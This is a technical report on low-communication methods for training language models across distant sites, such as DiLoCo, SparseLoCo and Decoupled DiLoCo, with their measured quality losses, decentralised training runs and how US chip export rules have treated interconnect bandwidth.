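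Dividing the model into fragments seems to help keep training stable, as well as spread out the network traffic. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports a test of overlap without this division. With an overlap of five steps, a model of 1.5 billion parameters became unstable after about 900 steps at H = 100 and after about 500 steps at H = 30. A plausible reason is that a late update to a few layers disturbs a model less than a late update to all of them. The rival method requires the replicas' weights to match only approximately. It uses "gossip" averaging, in which each replica mixes its weights with those of some of the others, so the replicas draw closer together without waiting for an exact average. Part of this mixing runs during calculation, and the replicas wait for the rest. A developer can shift work between the two parts, trading speed against stability.

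### Compressing the updates

Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit numbers are an example of quantisation, which stores each value less precisely. The other common way to shrink a message is sparsification, which leaves out most of the values. In "top-k" sparsification, a replica sends only the k values that have changed the most.

A replica that simply dropped the small values would lose them for good, including those of parameters that move slowly but steadily in one direction. Error feedback prevents this. Each replica keeps a record e of everything it has not yet sent. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, built a method called SparseLoCo around this idea. After its inner steps, each replica does the following:

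- It adds the new outer gradient to the record: e ← βe + Δᵢ, with β = 0.95.
- It selects the largest values in the record, quantises them and sends the result, s.
- It subtracts what it has sent: e ← e − s.

The shared weights then change by the average of all the messages, multiplied by the outer learning rate. Suppose a parameter's outer gradient is 0.01 in every round and the message includes only values above 0.03. The record for that parameter grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, 0.0285 and then 0.037, so the replica sends it in the fourth round.

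SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues found that top-k sparsification worked badly with DiLoCo's momentum, with or without error feedback. They noticed that the error record has a similar effect to momentum, since it also carries past changes into later updates. To check this, they gave each replica its own running total and removed the largest entries after every exchange, as error feedback does. The resulting model was nearly as good as one trained with ordinary DiLoCo.

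Douillard and colleagues reported that leaving values out of the outer gradient harmed the model much more than making them less precise, yet Sarfi and colleagues leave out 97 to 99 per cent of them. This apparent conflict probably arises because Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues' method, keeps its outer momentum and has no step that saves the dropped values for later.

The messages have to include the position of each value, which takes more room than the value itself. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet with SparseLoCo. The software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send every value at 32 bits. The replicas also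 exchanged data only every 30 steps, so the average amount of data per step fell by a factor of about 4,400.

For the whole model, one such message is about 2 gigabytes. Each replica selects different positions, so adding up the messages as they pass around a ring would lose much of the saving. Instead, every replica uploads its message to a commercial storage service and downloads everyone else's. With 20 replicas, each would upload about 2 gigabytes per round and download about 37. Because downloads grow with the number of replicas, heavy sparsification suits a modest number better than a very large one.

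Compression can also work with an exchange at every step. The start-up Nous Research makes each exchange tiny in its DeMo method and a successor called DisTrO. Each machine builds up its own momentum, converts it into frequencies with the same transform that JPEG uses for pictures, and sends only the strongest components. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* refines this by having the machines send just the sign of each component, plus or minus, and its position, which shrinks the messages more than threefold. The machines also start the next step while the results of the last one are still travelling, so the results of step 0 take effect in step 2.

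Sarfi and colleagues compared message sizes for a 512-million-parameter model trained on about 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, the replicas exchanged messages every 15 steps. The last column is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of values sent | Bits per value | One message | Exchanges | Total per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
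| Standard data parallelism | 100% | 16 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 8 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 8 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In all the versions of DiLoCo described so far, the replicas advance together. If one site slows down or a machine fails, the others eventually have to wait. This is a serious problem in large runs, because with enough chips some part of the system is always broken. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the waiting. Several learners each train one replica, and a central synchroniser, or "syncer", keeps the shared weights. The syncer does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

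Each learner trains continuously, without waiting for other learners or the syncer. After each step, it sends the syncer the number of steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment of the model. When an updated fragment arrives from the syncer, the learner overwrites its own version and continues training. This corresponds to α = 0 in Streaming DiLoCo, meaning no blending with the local version. Blending had been useful with two replicas at long overlaps, but with more learners, each local version matters less relative to the pooled result.

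The syncer handles one fragment at a time. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and H was 24, so one fragment was due to be synchronised at every step. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, to report. It then collects the fragment from those learners, combines their changes, applies the outer update and sends the result to all learners. Stalled learners miss that round.

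Most of the experiments used a quorum of one learner, which keeps the system running under almost any circumstances. But when learners run at different speeds, the syncer often merges the work of just one at a time, and in a test with mixed chips the resulting model was clearly worse. So the syncer also allows a grace period for slower learners to join. Each exchange has two training steps in which to finish. If a step takes 10 seconds, gathering a quorum takes 3 and synchronisation takes 6, then 11 of the 20 seconds are left over, and the syncer can spend most of them waiting without delaying any learner. With the grace period, the model was about as good as when the syncer waited for all eight learners.

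The syncer gives more weight to learners that have done more work. Each learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since the last update multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. With tokens counted in millions, a learner that has completed 24 steps of a million tokens each gets a weight of 24, and a slower learner that has completed 12 such steps gets 12. A third learner, which has lost half its chips and completed 24 steps of half a million tokens each, has processed as many tokens as the slower learner but gets a weight of only 6, because gradients from smaller batches are noisier.

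The syncer also changes how it averages the learners' outer gradients. These gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancel when averaged. With eight learners, the plain average is only about a third as long as each gradient. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update at its normal size however many learners take part.

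Douillard, Rush and colleagues also tried compressing the outer gradients from 16 bits per value. Using 4-bit integers worked about as well, but 2 bits and 1 bit were unusable. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, possibly because it carries its rounding errors over into later messages. The team also calculated the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy 95 per cent of the time when training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps. Standard data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 with 16-bit values or 0.84 with 4-bit values.

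Google DeepMind has also used the system over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a conventional run would reserve extra bandwidth, and nobody had done so here. The better evidence is that the distant learners ran at about the same speed as learners in a single data centre.

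Decoupled DiLoCo bears on two of the uncertainties Dean Ball raised in 2024, the distance between sites and the mixing of different chips. The team's learners were spread from the Midwest to the West of the United States. In a separate test, half the learners used one generation of Google's AI chips and half used another, and the slowest trailed the fastest by 18 per cent before the researchers added further delays. Mixing chips from different manufacturers would be harder. The system also depends on a syncer that all participants must trust, so it suits one company with several sites better than a group of strangers.

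### Pipeline parallelism over slow links

Every version of DiLoCo requires each site to hold a full copy of the model. A pipeline avoids this by splitting the model's layers among the sites. For a developer with many small groups of chips, a pipeline may be the only way to train a model too large for any one group.

Training over slow links is difficult because data has to cross the link during every step. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives an example from a start-up that trains models on volunteers' computers. The model has 7.5 billion parameters in 32 layers, and the activations between two layers take up 67 megabytes for one passage of about 4,000 tokens, at 32 bits per value. Sending them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 5 seconds. If every layer sits on a different machine, the transfers in a single forward pass take almost three minutes.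 The backward pass has to send as much again in the other direction, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. Over a data-centre network, each transfer between layers would take less than 6 milliseconds.

Pluralis deals with this by changing the model. Researchers had observed that some of the weight tables in large trained models use far fewer independent directions than they have room for. Pluralis restricts these tables to a small set of directions from the start. The sending machine can then compress the activations by a factor of up to 100, and the receiving machine can reconstruct them without loss. In Snewin's example, the transfer time falls from 5 seconds to 0.05 seconds. But the developer must design the model for this purpose, whereas DiLoCo works with ordinary models.

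When several machines hold the same layers, they still have to combine their gradients. Pluralis compresses that traffic by approximating each large table of gradients as the product of two narrow ones. A table of m rows and n columns has m × n values, while the two narrow tables together have (m + n) × r, where r is a small number the developer chooses. In Pluralis's public run, this shrank the gradients of one layer from about 800 megabytes to 12.5 megabytes.

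Larger models make pipelines easier to run over slow links. If a developer doubles the width of a model, the activations between layers double in size, but the calculation within each layer roughly quadruples. Each transfer then takes a smaller share of the time, unless the chips at each stage speed up to the same degree. Widening the model does not shorten the delay on the link, so the developer still has to keep many pieces of text in progress at once.

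### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across groups of chips than pre-training, because much of the work is generating answers. A group can generate an answer with just a copy of the model and a question, without exchanging anything with other groups. In the standard procedure, however, the chips generate each batch of answers with the newest version of the model, so they have to wait for the updated weights before starting the next batch.

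In asynchronous RL, the distant chips generate answers with an older version of the model, often two to five steps behind the current one, according to Epoch AI. New weights arrive in the background while the chips keep working. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, so answers can be sent over almost any connection. The weights are much larger. For a model with 32 billion parameters, they take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending them takes about eight and a half minutes at one gigabit per second. If a training step lasts five minutes, the distant chips work with a model about two steps old, which is within the usual range.

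Like DiLoCo, this method is not equivalent to the standard procedure, because the model learns partly from answers that its current version might not have given. The training chips also have to run each answer through the current model before using it for training, which adds computation.

Prime Intellect used the method for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed to the run. The developers discarded every group of answers that had all received the same score, because the model can't learn from such a group. The scattered machines therefore had to generate more answers for each training step, and they used about four times as much compute as the machines that did the training.

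So in a run of this kind, about four-fifths of the compute can come from chips with slow connections. A developer that spends more of its compute on RL can make more use of scattered chips, as long as each group of chips can hold a working copy of the model. The chips that update the weights still need fast links among themselves, or a method such as DiLoCo. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, but again used asynchronous RL.

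## How much is lost, and at what scale the methods have been tested

A developer who trains a model across distant sites can lose compute in two ways. Chips may stand idle while data crosses a slow link, and the finished model may be worse than one trained with the same number of operations at a single site. Idle time is easy to measure, and the newer methods keep it low. Measuring the loss of quality requires training two models that differ only in the training method, and few developers will pay for the second one. The best comparisons come from Google and use models that are small by current standards. The largest training runs over the internet were not compared with a matching single-site run.

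### How the loss changes with replicas and model size

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared standard training with DiLoCo at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight replicas, which synchronised every 30 steps. The researchers searched for the best learning rate and batch size in every case, and judged the models by evaluation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They also trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models instead of a full search.

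The table gives the change in loss relative to standard training, so a minus sign means that DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | Loss, standard training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

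Small differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute. Charles and colleagues found that under standard training the loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N², and cutting the loss by 1 per cent takes about 23 per cent more compute. By that conversion, a developer with eight replicas would have needed about 2.2 times as much compute to match standard training at 35 million parameters, and 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion. With four replicas at 10 billion parameters, the developer would have needed about 6 per cent more.

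DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, but it beat standard training at every model size tested, apparently because the occasional outer update with momentum helps. A developer with one large site can use the same method, so single-replica DiLoCo is a better baseline than standard training for measuring how much extra compute scattered chips require. Against that baseline, eight replicas required about 1.35 times as much compute at 2.4 billion parameters.

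Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty for using several replicas shrinks steadily as models grow, but it is less clear whether it keeps shrinking in larger models. Curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models predict that four replicas should match standard training at about 4 billion parameters and do slightly better at 10 billion. In the actual runs, four replicas were still behind at both sizes, and the gap in loss was 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 at 4 billion and 0.29 at 10 billion. Imperfect training settings could explain this. At 10 billion parameters, two ways of predicting the settings for single-replica DiLoCo gave losses 0.8 per cent apart, a larger difference than any of these gaps. The same curves predict that eight replicas would match standard training at about 10 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test eight replicas at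 that size.

When synchronisations were more than one step apart, longer intervals between them raised the loss, though less for larger models. The comparison with standard training barely changed when models were trained on up to 16 times as many tokens, with up to four replicas. That is reassuring, because many developers now train their models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### The cost of very many replicas

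Epoch AI used this study to estimate how much extra compute training over the internet would need. It calculated that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute 1.5-fold, and that 10,000 replicas would "naively" need six times as much compute as centralised training. The second figure follows from the first if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Reaching 10,000 replicas takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6.

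The 1.5 figure is a middling value for models of very different sizes. Going from one replica to eight required about 2.3 times the compute at 35 million parameters and 1.35 times at 2.4 billion. By the same arithmetic, using 10,000 replicas would require 37 times the compute for the small model, but only about four times for the larger one. If the penalty kept shrinking as models grew, the increase for a frontier model would be much smaller than Epoch AI's sixfold figure.

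However, the sixfold figure could easily be too low, because it assumes that each doubling of the replicas does the same damage as the last, while the measurements suggest that the damage grows. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss rose by 0.3 per cent from one replica to two, 0.4 per cent from two to four and 0.8 per cent from four to eight. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for the combined effect of model size and replicas. In the one that best predicted results they had held back, the penalty grows much faster than a simple power law, but they left the right formula as an open problem. Extending a curve from eight replicas to 10,000 cannot settle how large the penalty would be.

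Batch size also puts a practical limit on the number of replicas, because each batch of text is divided among them. If each of 10,000 replicas processes one 2,048-token passage per step, the batch contains 20 million tokens, more than most developers use. DeepSeek-V3's unusually large batch of 63 million tokens would give each replica about three passages.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, went beyond eight replicas, testing up to 128 on a model with 178 million parameters. They kept the total batch constant, so at 128 replicas each one processed two passages per step. DiLoCo performed worse as the number of replicas grew. They attribute this to interference, where changes that suit one replica's text conflict with changes that suit another's. Their method, IsoLoCo, adapts a technique from research on merging separately trained models.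 It evens out the strength of the different directions in each layer's combined update so that a few strong ones do not dominate. IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo by a margin that widened with the number of replicas, and it substantially narrowed the gap to standard training.

The merging rule behind IsoLoCo may not help in other systems. Google DeepMind's team tried it in Decoupled DiLoCo and found that plain averaging worked better, possibly because that system merges part of the model at almost every step. In *SPICE* (2026), each replica sends fewer values to more of the others, which also limits the damage as the number of replicas grows. These improvements are another reason to treat the sixfold figure as a rough guess about one version of DiLoCo. The figure matters mainly for volunteer networks, since a company joining its own data centres would need only a handful of replicas.

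### Google DeepMind's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo

Decoupled DiLoCo, the version in which no group of chips waits for the others, has been tested the most thoroughly. Douillard's summary reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for standard training. These figures appear to come from models with 5 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens (about 3 × 10²² FLOP) and tested on seven text and seven image benchmarks. The training was real and used eight learners, each with its own replica of the model.

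*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives results for other model sizes and amounts of training text, again with eight learners. The scores below are averages in per cent, from runs without hardware failures.

| Parameters | Tokens | Text, standard | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, standard | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
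| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Differences of less than a point mean little here, because the image average ranged from 58.5 to 59.4 when the team repeated standard training of the 5-billion-parameter model with different rates of simulated failure. That model's 2.1-point deficit on images is larger than that range, but it disappeared when the model trained on more text. Models that route each token to a few expert sub-networks, as most frontier models now do, also scored about the same as they did with standard training. The largest of these used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

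The results are more mixed after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Three of the 5-billion-parameter models went through the same light post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the model from standard training scored 21.4 per cent and the one from Decoupled DiLoCo 18.6. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the standard model scored 23.8 and the Decoupled DiLoCo model 35.4. A third model, trained with Decoupled DiLoCo under heavy simulated failures, scored 28.7 on GSM8K. The models were almost level before post-training, so with differences this large afterwards, one run of each kind is too few to tell which method produces the better assistant.

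The image average fell when the number of learners rose to 16. In a series of runs with 2 billion parameters and no failures, it was 36.8 with two learners, 37.6 with eight and 33.6 with 16, while the text average hardly changed. The team expects larger models and more text to reduce this loss. However, the best figures for running time also come from using 16 learners.

#### Running time when chips fail

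Those running-time figures come from simulations of systems with up to 2.4 million chips, whereas the team had thousands of real ones. The simulations assume that each chip fails once a year on average, so a chip in the largest system would fail every 13 seconds. Each failure interrupts the whole run under standard training, but only a sixteenth of it with 16 learners. The table shows the share of available computing time spent on useful training.

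| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, unable to continue with fewer chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| Standard training, able to continue with fewer chips (one learner) | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, a developer would get more than twice as much useful work from 16 learners as from one. Douillard's summary shows a wider gap for 1.2 million chips, 88 per cent against 27, but the lower figure is for an older kind of standard training that cannot continue with fewer chips. Standard training that can do so reaches 58 per cent.

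The assumed failure rate is high, as the team acknowledges. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's record for Llama 3 405B: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 415,000 do in Google's simulation. Standard training would then do useful work 69 to 80 per cent of the time, and training with 16 learners 96 to 98 per cent. The gain would still be large, and could outweigh a modest loss of quality. At the size of today's largest data centres, about 300,000 H100s, there would be much less to gain at Meta's failure rate, because standard training would already do useful work more than 88 per cent of the time.

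#### Distant sites, mixed chips and spare capacity

The team's test over real distances was the 12-billion-parameter run described in the last section, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It had eight learners, with three in the West of the United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Each synchronisation took longer than it would have inside one data centre but still fitted within a single training step, so the chips lost almost no time. The published results for this run cover speed but include no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model trained in the standard way, so the evidence about distance and the evidence about quality come from different experiments. This matters less than it may seem, because distance affects a model's quality only by changing when updates arrive.

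The test of mixed chips, on a model with 2 billion parameters, did measure quality. When the system waited for all eight learners at every exchange, the chips worked 84 per cent of the time and the model averaged 54.4 per cent on text and 37.6 per cent on images. When it waited for only one, the chips never stopped, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short grace period for slower learners kept the chips running and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0. So a developer can combine two generations of chips from one maker with almost no loss of quality or computing time, at least at this small scale.

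The team also tried adding chips that were free for only part of a run. It kept four learners working throughout and added up to 12 more for half of the work. With all 12, training took 62 per cent of the original time and the scores barely changed. Standard training with the same extra chips took 80 per cent of the original time. When the extra capacity was a quarter of the original, standard training took 7 per cent longer, because changing the number of chips took more time than the extra chips saved.

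### Training over the internet

The runs with contributed computers had worse connections and less reliable hardware, and some used far more compute than Google's published comparisons. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. Lidin and colleagues found that the finished model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which used about 40 per cent more compute, scored 41.7 per cent. Across a wider set of tests, Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

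INTELLECT-2 followed in 2025 and was still the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning (RL) run at the end of that year. It started from an existing model, so it is evidence that scattered machines can generate answers for RL, but not that they can pre-train a model.

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which ruled out hobbyists with home computers. A validator program tested samples of the submitted updates for whether they improved the model, and rejected those that looked copied or harmful. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but an average round had only about 17, and no round had more than 20. In a typical round the machines computed for 20 minutes and exchanged data for 70 seconds, so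 the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time.

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that other developers trained in single data centres. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.5 for LLM360 K2 and 65.6 for Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2 70B. These are good results given that it used about 13 per cent less compute than K2 and 43 per cent less than Llama 2 70B.

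These benchmark scores are still weak evidence about the method. Covenant AI used newer training text and finished with a selection that included instructions, mathematics and code, all of which can raise scores. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to get much better performance from the same compute. Measuring how much performance Covenant-72B lost to low-communication training would require a model trained in one place on the same text, and nobody has trained one. The developers also had to lengthen the schedule because there were fewer participants than planned, and to reduce the size of the outer updates when progress stalled late in training.

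Training at large scale does not guarantee a capable model. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Nous Research's Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, that had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 did better with about a fifth of the compute, though differences in training text may explain much of Consilience's poor result, and Nous Research was still training it.

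The main newer run, Pluralis-8B, is smaller. Avraham and colleagues describe how 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. That took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a little over a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total. Pluralis split the model into a pipeline of seven stages, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. This time the developers had a centralised run for comparison, and the loss stayed close to it throughout. However, for each unit of computing power, the network processed only 63 per cent as many tokens as a centralised group of H100s. A developer would need about 1.6 times as much hardware to finish in the same time.

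Covenant-72B appears to remain the largest completed pre-training run of this kind with published results. 0G, a company that develops decentralised AI systems, advertises a 2025 test of its DiLoCoX software with 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a test of a training framework, in contrast to Covenant-72B's finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports a plan to train a far larger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B, after the team behind that model had left.

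### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI puts that growth at 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

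Epoch AI doubted that the faster rate could last so long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is on the scale of GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from such comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

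Growth has since been slower than the trend. Covenant-72B, which falls within the range Epoch AI had already reported, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. If nobody has completed a larger run since March 2026, the average over two years is less than threefold a year, and the gap to the frontier has probably widened. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change it.

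Epoch AI also overestimated the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than one of the largest data centres. At that speed, the whole run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that the run took about 80 days, and that the network performed roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second when 20 machines took part. On those figures, the largest data centres are nearly 4,000 times faster.

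None of this limits what a large company can do with its own sites. But Google and OpenAI have not published the link speeds or efficiency losses of their multi-site runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those runs needed anything like DiLoCo.

### What a frontier-scale test would have to show

A convincing test would need at least 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much as Google used in its comparison at 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Nobody will train a second model of that size just for comparison. A developer could instead train pairs of smaller models, use them to predict what standard training would achieve at full size, and publish the prediction before the large run starts. The four-replica result at 10 billion parameters shows why this matters, because the run produced a small deficit where the curves had predicted a small advantage.

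The test should also resemble the case that matters for export controls, a company with perhaps four to 16 sites. Each site would hold thousands of chips and a copy of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the developer would state the speed of the links between sites. The developer would need to report results after reinforcement learning as well as after pre-training, since scores in Google's experiment differed much more after post-training than before it.

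Most importantly, the developer would have to report the total chip time needed to reach a given quality, because idle time and benchmark scores can each look harmless when reported separately. Suppose a method needs 6 per cent more operations, as four replicas did at 10 billion parameters, and keeps the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. The run then takes about 1.12 times as much chip time (1.06 / 0.95), so 100 scattered chips do the work of about 90 in one place. If the method instead needs 25 per cent more operations, as eight replicas did at 2.4 billion parameters, the 100 chips do the work of 76.

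## Whether the chip rules depend on connection speed

From October 2022 to late 2023, US export controls did not cover a powerful chip if its connections to other chips were slow enough. BIS then dropped that test, and its published limits now apply mainly to the chip's own computing power. Low-communication training lets developers train models over slow connections, so it weakens the chip rules only to the extent that they still rely on slowing those connections.

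### The 2022 limit and the A800 and H800

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090, for the kind of chip that trains AI models, to the agency's list of controlled goods. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. The entry covered a chip only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), from a US law firm, gives the wording for connection speed as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs", excluding volatile memory. BIS therefore added up the speeds in both directions of all a chip's connections to other chips, but left out those to its working memory.

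Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 and NVLink connections of 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that reached both, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either one. It kept the computing power and slowed the connections. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400. The H800's other main connection, which leads to the rest of the server and the site network, adds 128 gigabytes per second, bringing the total to 528, which is below the limit.

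The limit affected Chinese buyers inside the server, where NVLink runs. An H800 sends data to other servers through a network card, typically at 50 gigabytes per second each way, or 100 counting both directions. That is a sixth of what the rule allowed, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it. Connections between sites are even slower per chip because thousands of chips share them.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

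BIS removed "interconnect bandwidth" from its tests in October 2023. BIS's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. (One reply to a comment in the new rule states that BIS is keeping the connection test, but the new thresholds do not contain it.)

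BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the new thresholds. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as a restricted one. Suppose a designer cuts a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of 1,600, well below 4,800, but it also has a third of the area, so its density is still 6 and it needs a licence. Cutting the chip into four would avoid the rule, because each part would have a TPP of only 1,200, but a buyer would then need more than 13 parts to match one H100. BIS assumed that buyers could join small chips together, and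 responded by controlling the small chips instead of the links between them.

Sellers of chips in a middle band below these thresholds must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they need a licence. The band covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just outside the band. Its TPP is 2,368 and its area about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It has only about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power, but it has the same NVLink bandwidth, 900 gigabytes per second, and faster memory. The earlier H800 had more computing power than the H20 but slower connections.

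### Memory bandwidth and the H200

Fast memory made the H20 more useful than its TPP suggests, especially for generating text. To produce each new token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory. An H20 can read the 64 gigabytes of weights in a 32-billion-parameter model in 16 milliseconds, and an H100 can in 19. For a single answer, the H20 can therefore generate about 62 tokens per second and the H100 about 52. When a chip works on many answers at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit and the H100 generates more tokens per second.

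In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed this in a company filing. This made connection speed a ground for control again, but through an instruction to a company instead of a published threshold. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

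President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, which has the computing power of an H100 and much faster memory. In January 2026, BIS began considering applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits do not include connection speed. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

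| Chip | TPP | NVLink, both directions | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

### What may be sold to China in December 2026

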